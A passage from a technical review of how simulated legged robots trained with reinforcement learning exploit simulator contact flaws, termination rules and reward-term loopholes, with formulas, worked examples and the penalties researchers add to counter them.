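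PhysX, the physics engine used by Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab, replaces the friction cone with a flat-sided pyramid. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) reports that ODE and DART do the same. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of simulated robot hands, notes that this biases friction toward the pyramid's corners. The floor therefore pushes a diagonally dragged foot slightly sideways as well as backward, and a policy could learn to steer with that push. Grip also varies with direction, so a robot could gain grip by turning its body. If a four-sided pyramid just fits inside the cone, maximum friction halfway between two corners is only 71% of the maximum at a corner.

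MuJoCo keeps the round cone and softens the contact. A foot that carries weight sinks a little into the floor, and a sliding foot feels a force while it is still above the floor. The survey gives the height at which this happens as

$$\Delta t \cdot \mu \cdot \lVert c_T \rVert$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $c_T$ the sliding velocity. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, a friction coefficient of 1 and a foot sliding at 1 metre per second, the gap is 5 millimetres. MuJoCo's documentation also concedes that friction may take less energy out of a sliding foot than it should, which would make dragging a foot cheaper than it is in reality. The developers call these effects numerically small, and argue that they hardly matter because real materials deform too, especially the soft parts with which robots touch things.

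The softening also gives contacts some sideways slack. According to *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), the amount should depend on the materials, but MuJoCo sets it arbitrarily. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) lists slowly slipping grasps among the artefacts users should expect from simulators. The equivalent in a walking robot would be a planted foot that creeps, which a policy could use to shift its stance without taking a step.

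Sinking can be considerable. In a test that dropped a model of the humanoid robot Atlas, MuJoCo let the robot overlap the floor by tens of millimetres, while Dojo, a simulator that solves the rigid problem, kept it above. What happens next depends on the settings. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, which documents another simulator and follows MuJoCo's convention, gives the acceleration that corrects an overlap $\phi$ as

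$$a_{\text{ref}} = -b\,\dot\phi - k\,\phi$$

The contact model is a spring of stiffness $k$ with damping $b$, meant to return the foot to the surface without overshoot. With less damping, the floor would give back part of the energy of each landing, and a policy could bounce on it.

Engines also save time by limiting how many times they refine their estimate of the contact forces. The example settings in Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* allow 8 to 64 rounds for positions. When Bullet, another engine, reaches its limit, it returns its current estimate and corrects the remaining error with a spring and damper. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) warns that this can make it unreliable. A policy might therefore gain from jamming the body into postures with many simultaneous contacts, where the estimate is worst.

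With a long time step, a fast-moving limb can pass through a thin object between two collision checks, or end up deep inside a thick one. A foot travelling at 5 metres per second, for example, covers 25 millimetres in a 5-millisecond step. Continuous collision detection examines the path between checks, but it is switched off in the Isaac Lab example.

The simplest shortcut is to leave collisions out. HumanoidBench does this by letting only its humanoid's feet touch the ground. *ManiSkill3* (2024), another GPU simulator, follows Isaac Lab in removing most collision shapes from its four-legged robots, leaving only those on the feet, ankles and body. A shin without a collision shape can swing through a step. It also incurs no collision penalty, such as the one in legged_gym, because the engine never registers the hit.

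All of these uses are possible in principle, but developers have reported only a few of them.

### One leg passing through the other

The plainest case comes from the 2018 contest. In the volume by Kidziński and colleagues, the third-placed team, Sergey Kolesnikov, Oleksii Hrinchuk and Anton Pechenko, write that their skeleton sometimes crossed its legs early in the competition because the simulator let one leg pass through the other. They added a penalty to their training reward:

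$$p = 10 \cdot \min\{\, \mathbf{h} \cdot (\mathbf{l} \times \mathbf{r}),\; 0 \,\}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{h}$, $\mathbf{l}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ run from the pelvis to the head, the left toe and the right (prosthetic) foot. The size of their scalar triple product, $\mathbf{h} \cdot (\mathbf{l} \times \mathbf{r})$, is the volume of a slanted box with the three vectors as edges. The sign is positive if the shorter turn from the left foot to the right is counterclockwise when viewed from the head, and negative if it is clockwise. Swapping the feet therefore flips the sign. The minimum discards positive values, so only the reversed arrangement is penalized.

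For example, if the head is 0.6 metres straight above the pelvis, and each foot is 0.1 metres behind the pelvis and 0.1 metres out to its own side, the triple product is 0.012 and the penalty is zero. If the feet are swapped, the product is −0.012 and the skeleton loses 0.12 points. The team had also rescaled the contest's reward so that a perfect time step earned only 0.2. If they applied the penalty after rescaling, crossing the legs took away more than half of the best possible reward for a time step.

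The formula's result depends on how far forward the feet are as well as on whether the legs cross. If both feet of the same skeleton are moved 0.1 metres in front of the pelvis, the signs change, so uncrossed legs lose points and crossed legs do not. The penalty works as intended only when the line from the head through the pelvis meets the ground in front of the feet. Whether that held throughout a stride depends on how far the trunk leaned and which point the simulator used as the pelvis position.

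The fifth-placed team, from Alibaba, measured crossing more directly. Their penalty grew the further the left foot strayed to the right of the pelvis, or the right foot to the left. They called the gait "scissor legs" and found that it became very brittle when the commanded direction changed sharply. Ljungström, who came fourth, penalised crossed legs because they usually made the skeleton trip over itself. If the skeleton's legs could pass through each other, it presumably fell because it lost its balance.

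A skeleton that moves one leg through the other is using a gap in the simulator's physics that nobody meant to reward, but no team showed that this raised its score. The third-placed team assumed that crossing led to worse policies and published no comparison with and without the penalty for it. The behaviour is therefore a documented use of a simulator flaw but only a weak example of an exploit, since it may have lowered the score overall.

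Kolesnikov and Hrinchuk came second in 2019, and both they and the third-placed team again penalized crossover steps. According to Song and colleagues, the penalty encouraged more natural steps. They describe that year's model as having three spheres on each foot that make contact with the ground. These spheres do not stop the shins from passing through each other. But people also take crossover steps without their legs touching, so the return of the penalty does not prove that the legs were still passing through each other.

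### The obstacle as a stepping stone

In the 2017 contest, balls lay in the skeleton's path. One team in the volume by Kidziński and colleagues gave its policy slightly inflated obstacle sizes so that the skeleton would clear the obstacles more reliably. During training, the skeleton began to step on a large obstacle deliberately and use it to move forward. It never mastered "this exploitation of the environment", which the team attributed to limited training time.

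A skeleton that seeks out obstacles arguably departs from the 2017 task, which Song and colleagues describe as running as fast as possible while avoiding obstacles. But the contest scored distance, and its organisers wanted controllers that could cope with unfamiliar ground. Although the trick surprised people, it served these aims, much as stepping on stones helps a person cross a stream.

This verdict could change if the simulated ball returned more energy than the foot put into it. The skeleton would then be exploiting an error in the contact model, and correcting it would remove the gain. The team measured neither the energy nor the distance gained. Without such measurements, stepping on the ball looks like a half-learned skill.

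### Training with a less accurate simulator

OpenSim's integrator, which advances the motion through time, has an adjustable accuracy. In 2017, Stelmaszczyk and his partner found that the simulator took about 99% of their computing time. They used a line of code posted by another competitor to loosen the accuracy from 0.1% to 3%, which made their simulations run about three times as fast. They worried because the contest's server still used 0.1%, but they noticed no significant difference in the scores.

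The team could not have cheated by loosening the accuracy, because the server checked every run at the stricter setting. Any trick that depended on the larger errors would have failed there and lost them points. By training in one simulator and being scored in another that differed mainly in numerical error, they accidentally ran a small version of the test for exploits. The result suggests that their skeleton's gait did not depend on errors that appear at 3% accuracy and disappear at 0.1%.

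The test could have missed a lot. The team's final five submissions scored 18.63, 18.53, 16.14, 15.19 and 14.5 metres, a spread of more than 4 metres, so a loss of about a metre would have been hard to detect. Their skeleton also moved at less than half the speed of the winner's, and a faster one hits the ground harder. Most importantly, the accuracy setting does not change which bodies collide or how the contact forces work, so legs that pass through each other at 3% also do so at 0.1%.

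By 2018, lowering the simulator's accuracy during training had become common. Kidziński and colleagues report that participants did this early on and then fine-tuned their policies at the official setting. Fine-tuning gives a policy time to unlearn any dependence on the errors that lower accuracy causes, so these teams' scores cannot show whether their policies ever relied on those errors.

### Standing on the edge

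The best evidence of a contact exploit comes from robots that cross gaps, stairs and boxes. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, trained a small four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to jump across gaps twice its own length. They noticed that on hard obstacles the simulated robot tended to step close to the edge, which saved energy, and that the habit did not transfer well to the real robot. They added a penalty:

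$$r_{clearance} = -\sum_{i} c_i\, M[p_i]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if foot $i$ touches the ground and 0 otherwise, and $M[p_i]$ is 1 if the foot's position $p_i$ lies within 5 centimetres of an edge.

They then sent 256 simulated robots over obstacle courses, using policies trained with and without the penalty. Without it, the robots stepped on edges more than twice as often, at 0.08 contacts per time step against 0.03. They also got slightly further, covering 0.99 of the course on average against 0.98, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between robots. The simulated distance alone gave no reason to add the penalty, and perhaps a faint reason to remove it. In five trials on the real robot for each terrain and difficulty, the policy trained without the penalty often fell.

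Zhuang, Yao and Zhao (2024), in *Humanoid Parkour Learning*, saw the same behavior in a two-legged robot, the Unitree H1, which they trained in Isaac Gym. They write that in tasks such as leaping the robot "tends to exploit the edge". To counter this, they placed invisible obstacles at the edges and scattered points over the robot's body. Each point that enters an obstacle adds a penalty proportional to its depth times its speed. The paper's three experiments test other parts of the method, so they do not show how much the penalty helped.

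Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, provide the missing comparison for a humanoid, the Unitree G1. They explain that policies save effort by taking shorter steps, which often put the foot on the nearest edge, and that this works in simulation because the contact physics is simplified. Their software finds sharp edges in any terrain from the angles between neighbouring surfaces, then penalises points inside the foot that enter the zone around an edge, again according to their depth and speed. They tested each policy on 1,000 simulated robots for 10,000 time steps and ran ten trials per terrain on the real robot.

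| Terrain | Edge penalty | Success in simulation | Share of foot on the ground | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | Yes | 100% | 0.77 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs up | No | 100% | 0.68 | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | Yes | 99.95% | 0.67 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | No | 99.82% | 0.50 | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | Yes | 100% | 0.84 | 8 of 10 |
| Deep gap | No | 99.94% | 0.21 | 3 of 10 |

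At the deep gap, the policy trained without the penalty put only about a fifth of the foot on solid ground. It almost never failed in simulation, but it failed seven times out of ten on the real robot. The policy trained with the penalty also became less reliable at the same gap, dropping from 100% success in simulation to 80% on the robot. Both policies ran on the same robot with the same motors and camera, so the much larger drop without the penalty suggests that poor footholds caused the extra failures. Each terrain had only ten trials, but over all three terrains the penalised policy succeeded 28 times out of 30 and the other 17.

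Stepping on edges therefore fits the definition of an exploit well. It scores almost perfectly in simulation but works much less well in the real world, and the designers added penalties to discourage it. It is less clear which flaw the policies exploit. Zhu and colleagues blame contact, because real edges are unpredictable and feet slip off them, and one of their photographs shows the robot falling after it stepped on a stair edge. Zhuang and colleagues instead say that standing at an edge is sensitive to motor error, and Cheng and colleagues saw their robot sometimes miss the edge altogether. If imprecise foot placement is the problem, the simulator's contact forces might be good enough, and the policy would be relying on unrealistically precise steps. Adding placement errors to the simulation without changing its contact model would help separate the two explanations.

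The fix depends on the terrain. *Walking with Terrain Reconstruction* (2024) applies a full penalty within 2.5 centimetres of an edge and half the penalty from 2.5 to 5 centimetres. *RPL* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk in several directions, found an edge zone too strict for stairs. The treads were 25 centimetres deep and the robot's feet were 21 centimetres long, so a 5-centimetre zone would penalise part of the sole wherever the robot placed its foot on the tread. On stairs, *RPL* instead checks a grid of points across the sole and penalises those without proper support. It keeps the edge penalty for stepping stones.

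*MARG* (2025) and *T-GMP* (2026) describe similar penalties for legged robots, so stepping with only part of the foot on the ground is evidently common. All of these fixes change the training reward, not the simulator. A simulated floor still supports a robot with a fifth of its foot on the ground, so a team that omits the penalty can expect the behavior to return.

### Sliding, bouncing and missing collisions

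The evidence for other contact exploits in GPU-parallel training is weaker. Foot sliding is a known artefact of the engines. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* notes that users have seen unphysical behaviour in MuJoCo when objects slip, and *T-GMP* penalises poorly supported feet partly to prevent slipping. But neither paper shows a policy that scored well because simulated friction was wrong, and a robot may slide because it has not yet learned to place its feet.

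Differences between simulated and real contact can also make a policy fail when it hasn't exploited the simulator. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) describes BRUCE, a humanoid trained in MJX, the version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. In one hardware test the policy failed because the foot bounced too much as it stepped, a problem more common on hard concrete. The paper recommends modelling the springiness of the contact better and varying it during training. It doesn't suggest that the policy had benefited from soft simulated ground, and the policy had probably just not been trained on hard ground.

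When Cheng and colleagues gave their simulated robot a noisy map of the terrain, it appeared to bump its legs into obstacles to find out where they were. It still covered 0.82 of the course, but stepped on edges far more often than the other versions. Finding obstacles by touch is sensible for a robot with poor vision, but collisions do no damage in the simulator, so this behavior belongs with the gaits that come from missing constraints.

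Missing self-collision is still mostly a risk inferred from the benchmarks' design. *ManiSkill3* documents which collision shapes it removed but reports no policy that exploited their absence. A four-legged robot on flat ground may gain little from passing its legs through each other, and the 2018 teams thought that doing so hurt their skeletons more than it helped.

Deep penetration could easily escape notice. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the word "penetration" does not appear in the Isaac Gym paper, and that Isaac Lab's contact sensor reports force, duration and average contact point but not contact quality. It also warns that published penetration depths for different engines are not comparable. Developers would have to measure the depth themselves to catch a policy that walked with its feet a centimetre inside the floor.

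## Exploits of termination rules

A termination condition affects how long a policy keeps earning or losing reward, and the policy can often control when the condition triggers.

Most locomotion tasks need a termination rule. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ends an episode when the robot's root, roughly its pelvis, is less than 60 centimetres above its lowest foothold, or when the robot touches itself. This keeps the policy from exploring states it cannot recover from and, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, saves computing time.

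A termination rule also helps define the task. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2024 experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the height limit from a humanoid walking task. They then searched for many different gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and found one in which the humanoid travelled without using its feet. This was not an exploit, because they had asked for unusual footwork. But the height limit had been excluding gaits that the reward for forward speed would have accepted.

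### Falling at once and standing still

Suppose the deductions for effort and rough motion outweigh the reward for walking, so that a simulated robot loses 0.5 points at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying upright forever is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times (-0.5) = \frac{-0.5}{1 - 0.99} = -50$$

If the episode ended on the first step, the robot would lose only 0.5 points. Even if it takes 20 steps to fall, it loses only about 9. Until the robot walks well enough to earn more than it loses, its best policy is to fall as fast as it can, which gives it little practice at walking.

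A designer can penalize falling, but in this example the penalty has to be about 50 points or more. Isaac Lab's settings for the H1 humanoid, which Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces, give termination a weight of −200. At the same discount factor and in the same units, that penalty outweighs a steady loss of up to about 2 points a step.

The opposite failure comes from paying too much for survival. Let the robot earn a bonus $b$ for every step without a fall and a further $f$ for every step it walks, and let $p$ be the chance that a step of walking ends in a fall. Standing still is worth $b/(1-\gamma)$, and walking is worth $(b+f)/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. Standing still pays better when

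$$b > f\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma p}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ again, an inexperienced policy that falls on one step in ten earns more by standing still if the bonus is more than a tenth of the reward for walking. If the policy falls once in a hundred steps, the bonus would have to exceed the walking reward, and if it falls once in a thousand, the bonus would have to be ten times that reward. So the bonus does most harm early in training, when walking is still risky. A policy that settles into standing also stops practicing walking, so it doesn't learn to walk more safely.

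### Survival bonuses in practice

In 2017, Stelmaszczyk's team used a small survival bonus that helped skeletons that had been jumping in place to take a first step. Stelmaszczyk does not explain why it worked. Perhaps early attempts at a step ended in a fall before earning any reward, and the bonus led the skeleton to learn balance first by rewarding it for staying up.

A larger bonus made training go wrong again. Stelmaszczyk shows the result in an animation but doesn't describe it or give the size of either bonus, so this is evidence that a bonus can be too large but doesn't establish the limit. Jumping in place scored badly, so it was a local optimum. A skeleton that collects too much of the bonus exploits only the team's own training reward.

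Current settings differ widely. *Parameter Tuning Guide*, zeulewan's notes on training the Unitree G1, lists a reward of 0.15 for staying alive and up to 1.0 for following the commanded speed. If standing still earned no speed reward, it would earn more than walking only for a robot that fell about once every 15 steps while walking.

*A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs* (2025) trains a humanoid with extra limbs to imitate a recording of a person walking. Its reward weights survival at 5.0 a step and the five imitation terms at 0.22 in total. By the same formula, imitation would earn more than standing still only if the robot fell less than about once in 2,250 steps. The designers chose these weights on purpose, under the motto "Survive First, Imitate Later", so that the robot could leave the recorded motion when it was about to fall.

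Robots can also learn to stand still when the reward includes no explicit bonus. In *Legged robots stand still*, RainJCloude describes training the four-legged Solo-12 in Isaac Orbit with reward functions written for ANYmal. After several falls, the robot tended to stand still, although it earned reward for following commands. The cause is unclear because the user had also changed the robot and the termination condition.

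*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports a clearer case. On stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, and with the ordinary speed reward it never crossed. Adding a bonus whenever the robot's forward speed was within a band around the commanded speed fixed this. Stopping earned less reward than a successful crossing would have, so this too was a local optimum, but it was hard to leave because falling lost reward.

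Repeated hopping has recurred in a jumping task. In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity* (2026), a four-legged robot has to take off at a commanded velocity, and one local optimum was a series of small hops. The designers rewarded the robot for reaching the launch velocity at a single instant, and it learned to wind up before the jump. They also ended the episode and applied a large penalty if the robot launched badly. Here the termination condition helped training because the robot spent less time in unproductive states.

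A bonus can also fail because the robot can never earn it. *PhySA* (2026) describes moving a training reward from Gymnasium's standard humanoid to the Unitree G1. The original bonus required the body to be at least 1.1 metres high, but the G1 stands 0.793 metres tall, so it lost 10 points a step however well it stood. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty over a long episode approaches −1,000, so the reward would have strongly favoured ending the episode early if the policy could do so.

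The repair set the threshold at 76.9% of standing height, or 0.61 metres for the G1. The share of steps on which the robot received the bonus rose from 0% to 94.1%. The experiment still did not produce the smoother motion it was meant to reproduce, so the broken bonus did not fully explain the failed replication.

### The healthy reward in Gymnasium

Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, gives its simulated walkers a "healthy reward" of 1 for each step. In the one-legged Hopper task, healthy means the torso is above 0.7 metres and leans less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. A hopper that stands for all 1,000 steps scores nearly 1,000 points, about 26% of the task's listed reward threshold of 3,800.

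Gymnasium's maintainers found that the tasks had also been giving this reward when the body was unhealthy. The version histories in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* and *Walker2D* list the fix under version 5 and no earlier attempt. The first versions date from 2016, and version 5 came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0 on 8 October 2024, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

With default settings, the error added only one point per episode, because the episode ended at the first unhealthy step. A hopper scoring 3,800 gained less than 0.03% from it. The error mattered more for a policy early in training. If the hopper fell on its tenth step, one-tenth of its bonus for staying healthy came from the error. This may be why the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports faster learning after the fix.

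The error was therefore a scoring bug with little effect on the standard score, rather than an exploit. It lasted a long time in tasks that the maintainers estimate hundreds if not thousands of papers have used. Walker2D versions 2 to 4 had another fault: the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Scores from different versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

The 2024 release also added an option to give no point for the step on which the pole falls in CartPole, a task about balancing a pole on a cart. Rewarding the last step is an easy mistake, because the code must check whether the body has fallen before it gives the reward.

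Even a correct termination condition can make an algorithm look better than it is. The documentation of imitation, a library for learning from demonstrations, warns that the condition leaks information about the task, and advises researchers who rely on tasks with such conditions to disclose this. An algorithm that learns only to prolong episodes, and not to move forward, will still score fairly well on Hopper.

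### Clipping negative rewards

The legged_gym code can prevent a negative total from making a quick fall attractive. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the guide to an extended version of the code, documents this option under the name only_positive_rewards. It adds up all the terms for a step and replaces any total below zero with zero:

$$r_{clipped} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k r_k\right)$$

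In the earlier example, the robot's loss of 0.5 a step becomes 0, so the reward for staying upright totals 0 instead of −50. Falling no longer has an advantage, and once the robot earns a positive reward on some steps, staying upright gives a higher total reward than falling.

The drawback of clipping a step's total reward at zero is that further penalties then have no effect. In the reward that Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal, perfect tracking of speed and turning adds 1.5 times the length of the time step, and vertical movement of the body subtracts 4 times the square of its speed, multiplied by the same length. Leaving the other terms aside, the two cancel when the body moves up or down at about 0.61 metres per second. With clipping, a robot that bounces at 2 metres per second gets the same reward as one that bounces at 0.61, and slowing from 2 to 1 gains it nothing.

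Clipping can also favour motion that concentrates its penalties in a few steps. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for tracking at each of two steps and incurs 1.2 points of penalties for jerky motion across them. If the penalties are split evenly, the robot earns 0.4 points per step, or 0.8 in total. If they all fall on one step, that step's total is −0.2, which clipping raises to 0, so the robot earns 1 point in total. Without clipping, it would earn 0.8 points either way.

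This loophole is inferred from the formula. To confirm that a policy uses it, one would need to log the total before clipping, show that the bad steps cluster below zero, and check whether they disappear after retraining without clipping.

### Time limits mistaken for falls

An episode also ends when time runs out, however well the robot was walking. Rudin and colleagues stop each episode after 20 seconds, or 1,000 policy steps. Their training method includes a critic, a second network that predicts how much discounted reward is still to come. The critic learns from the target

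$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is its own prediction for the next state and $d$ is 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 otherwise.

A robot that trots steadily might earn 1 point a step. In the middle of an episode, its future rewards are worth close to 100 points. If the code sets $d$ to 1 when time runs out, the critic learns to expect no further reward from the same trot. Neither the policy nor the critic receives the time remaining, so the critic cannot distinguish the two situations and its predictions become worse for both.

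The correction, called bootstrapping, is to keep $d$ at 0 for a time-out, so that the critic's prediction stands in for the reward the robot would have earned later. Rudin and colleagues compared training with and without bootstrapping on flat and rough terrain. The robots could learn either way, but bootstrapping raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

They noted that the Gym interface of the time did not distinguish the two kinds of ending and that Stable-Baselines, a popular set of training programs, did not account for the difference. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, Gym version 0.26 replaced the single signal "done" with two, "terminated" for a true end and "truncated" for an interruption. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that the last state before a time limit is not terminal, because the body could have moved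 on from it. In LeggedGym-Ex, an extended version of legged_gym, the *legged robot config* has the time-out signal on by default.

Treating a time limit as a fall mostly makes learning worse, and a policy cannot gain much from it because it cannot observe the clock or speed it up. A policy has more to gain if the code penalises an ending that depends on the robot's own success. In July 2025 the user TheWill-Of-D (2025) proposed a change to ksim, a robot-training library, arguing that the library penalised the policy for reaching the end of an episode. That penalty might teach the policy to avoid gaits that stay stable for long. Another contributor asked whether the user had tested the change and said that a setting already controlled whether this ending counted as good or bad. The failure is plausible, but the exchange does not show that a robot ever learned it.

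*Light-Loco-Parkour* ends an episode when the robot comes within 2 metres of the edge of its patch of terrain. It treats this as a time-out because faster robots reach the edge sooner, and counting it as a failure would punish them for covering ground. It also treats a joint speed above 50 radians per second as a time-out, because such speeds usually signal a numerical problem. The second choice may have a drawback, because if a policy is still credited with expected future reward after the time-out, the ending itself gives it no reason to keep its joints slow.

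### Constraints as terminations

Large penalties can teach a robot to fall on purpose, because falling ends the episode and stops the penalties. If negative rewards are clipped to zero, some penalties have no effect. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) removes the penalties from the reward. Instead, a robot that exceeds a limit on its behaviour, such as a maximum motor torque, has some chance of losing all future reward.

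At each step the method measures how far the robot exceeds each limit $i$, which gives a violation $c_i^+$, and computes a termination probability

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{max}\; \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^{max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i^{max}$ is the highest probability that limit can produce. The torque limit for the Solo-12 robot was 3 newton-metres. If $c_i^{max}$ is 2 newton-metres and the robot now exceeds the limit by 1, the probability is half of $p_i^{max}$. The simulated robot keeps moving, and the calculation multiplies its current and future rewards by $1-\delta$.

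A robot that earns 1 point a step with a discount factor of 0.99 has a discounted total of 99 under this method if it never breaks a limit. If at every step it breaks one badly enough for a 10% chance of termination, the total drops to about 8. Larger violations lower it further, up to the cap, so bad behaviour does not stop being penalised once the robot's reward reaches zero.

The method needs rewards that are never negative. If a robot received −0.5 points a step, constantly breaking its limits would cut its total loss from about 50 points to about 4, so breaking them would become the best policy. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the method to train a robot to cross obstacles, therefore adds a survival bonus of 0.5 a step and clips any total that is still negative. The bonus and clipping have side effects that the method might otherwise have avoided, although the limits themselves remain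 outside the clipped reward.

Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared versions of the method in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each. Ending all future reward at the slightest violation gave a return of 0. They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never receives feedback to learn from. An alternative based on penalties in the learning algorithm reached a return of 593 and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time. CaT reached 683 and exceeded the limit 0.5% of the time.

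One method caps the probability of ending the episode at 5% for limits that a robot will inevitably break while learning, then raises the cap to 25%. For knee and body collisions and excessive foot forces, the probability can reach 100% throughout training. *Stubborn* (2026) uses a similar idea to help humanoids learn to recover from disturbances. When the robot strays too far from the motion it should copy, the episode ends with only a set probability at each step. At 1%, the robot would have about 100 steps on average to get back, whereas ending the episode immediately would give it no practice at recovering.

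Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran CaT on the physical Solo-12, with ten attempts at each obstacle for each of four training runs. One version earned a reward for following the commanded speed. Another treated following the command as a constraint, so ignoring it risked termination. A third enforced its style rules, such as keeping the body level, even on obstacles.

| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average success | Time over torque limit |
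|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style rules always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The style rules worked poorly on obstacles because a robot cannot climb a platform as high as its own body while staying level. The robot trained with a speed reward often stopped before sideways stairs, much as the *Light-Loco-Parkour* policy stopped before its balance beams. By standing at the bottom of the stairs, a robot loses some tracking reward but avoids violating any limit that could cut off its future reward.

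Success on the sideways stairs doubled when standing still counted as breaking a constraint. The same robots exceeded the torque limit more than three times as often. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the robots were more likely to try unsafe movements to follow the command.

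## Penalty and tracking-reward loopholes in legged robot training

Most teams that train legged robots on graphics processors reward the robot for following a commanded velocity and subtract penalties for rough or wasteful motion, rather than using constraints that cut off future reward. A robot can score well on this sum without walking properly, either because no term covers what it does wrong or because the relevant weight is too small.

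### What each term is for

Rudin and colleagues published the weights of their legged_gym reward. The two tracking terms use the function

$$\phi(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{0.25}\right)$$

which equals 1 when the error $x$ is zero and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The code also multiplies every weight by the length of a policy step, 0.02 seconds, which the table leaves out.

| Term | Quantity | Weight | Motion it encourages or discourages |
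|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | $\phi$(commanded − actual) | +1 | Moving at the commanded speed and direction |
| Turning rate | $\phi$(commanded − actual) | +0.5 | Turning as commanded |
| Vertical velocity | Square | −4 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates | Sum of squares | −0.05 | Rocking |
| Joint acceleration and speed | Sum of squares | −0.001 | Jerky limbs |
| Joint torque | Sum of squares | −0.00002 | Straining |
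| Change in joint targets | Sum of squares | −0.25 | Rapid switching of commands to the motors |
| Collisions | Number | −0.001 | Walking on knees or shanks, kicking steps |
| Foot air time | Seconds in the air − 0.5, summed over feet | +2 | Short, shuffling steps |

According to the paper, the penalties on vertical, roll and pitch motion prevent uncommanded body movement, and the penalties on joints and collisions make the motion smoother and more natural. Other teams add a penalty for foot slip, which is when a foot slides while touching the ground. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) lists foot slip among the penalties in common use.

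Even with all nine terms, Rudin and colleagues' policies often dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low until the team tuned the weights. The published formula does little to discourage either fault. It has no term for body height, and it doesn't count a dragged foot as a collision. The penalty for a dragged shank is 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 point for perfect velocity tracking, so a robot that dragged all four shanks would lose 0.4% of that point.

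The reward *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) lists for another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, is stricter on both counts. Its penalty for a collision equals its reward for perfect velocity tracking, and its penalty for a body 5 centimetres too high or too low is 7.5% of that. Rudin and colleagues do not say how the leg-dragging policies scored against a clean trot, so dragging may have been an exploit or just a poor local optimum.

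### What a motionless robot earns

The constant 0.25 in $\phi$ comes from the published formula, and LeggedGym-Ex has the same default. A robot that ignores a command to walk at speed $v^*$ has an error of $v^*$. At 0.3 metres per second it therefore keeps

$$\exp\left(-\frac{0.3^2}{0.25}\right) = \exp(-0.36) \approx 0.70$$

of the reward for linear velocity. If the command is to go straight ahead, it also keeps the whole reward for turning correctly, because it isn't turning.

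| Commanded speed (m/s) | Linear velocity reward kept | Both tracking rewards kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 35% |

When the commanded speed is 0.3 metres per second, a robot that tracks it perfectly earns only 0.30 points a step more than one that stands still. Walking also incurs penalties that a motionless robot avoids. The vertical velocity penalty alone cancels the entire gain if the body moves up and down at about 0.27 metres per second. At a commanded speed of 0.1 metres per second, the gain is 0.04 points, and vertical motion of 0.1 metres per second cancels it.

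Standing still may therefore be the best policy under this reward when the commanded speed is very low. It would then be an exploit, although a designer may not care whether a robot obeys a command to creep. At higher commanded speeds, a robot that can walk smoothly earns more by walking, and one that stands still is stuck in a local optimum. Rudin and colleagues' training schedule helps such a robot escape. If the robot covers less than half the distance its command requires, it starts the next episode on easier terrain, where walking is less likely to end in a fall.

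A narrower kernel would reduce the reward for standing still. If 0.05 replaced 0.25, a motionless robot commanded to move at 0.3 metres per second would earn only 17% of the linear reward. But an untrained robot needs some reward for its first clumsy steps, and a narrow kernel gives it almost none when the commanded speed is high. Even the usual kernel has this problem at a commanded speed of 2 metres per second, where standing still earns about 0.0000001 and moving at half a metre per second earns 0.0001.

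The Go1 reward uses the same kernel, and its designers start with slow commands and raise them as training progresses. When Ma and colleagues fixed the command at 2 metres per second instead, the policy made little progress. Their own reward for the task used

$$\exp(-|v - 2|)$$

which gives a motionless robot 0.14 and rises steadily from there. The policy learned without a schedule. At a command of 0.3 metres per second, though, a kernel of this shape would leave a motionless robot 74% of the reward, slightly more than the usual one.

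### Hopping and lifted legs

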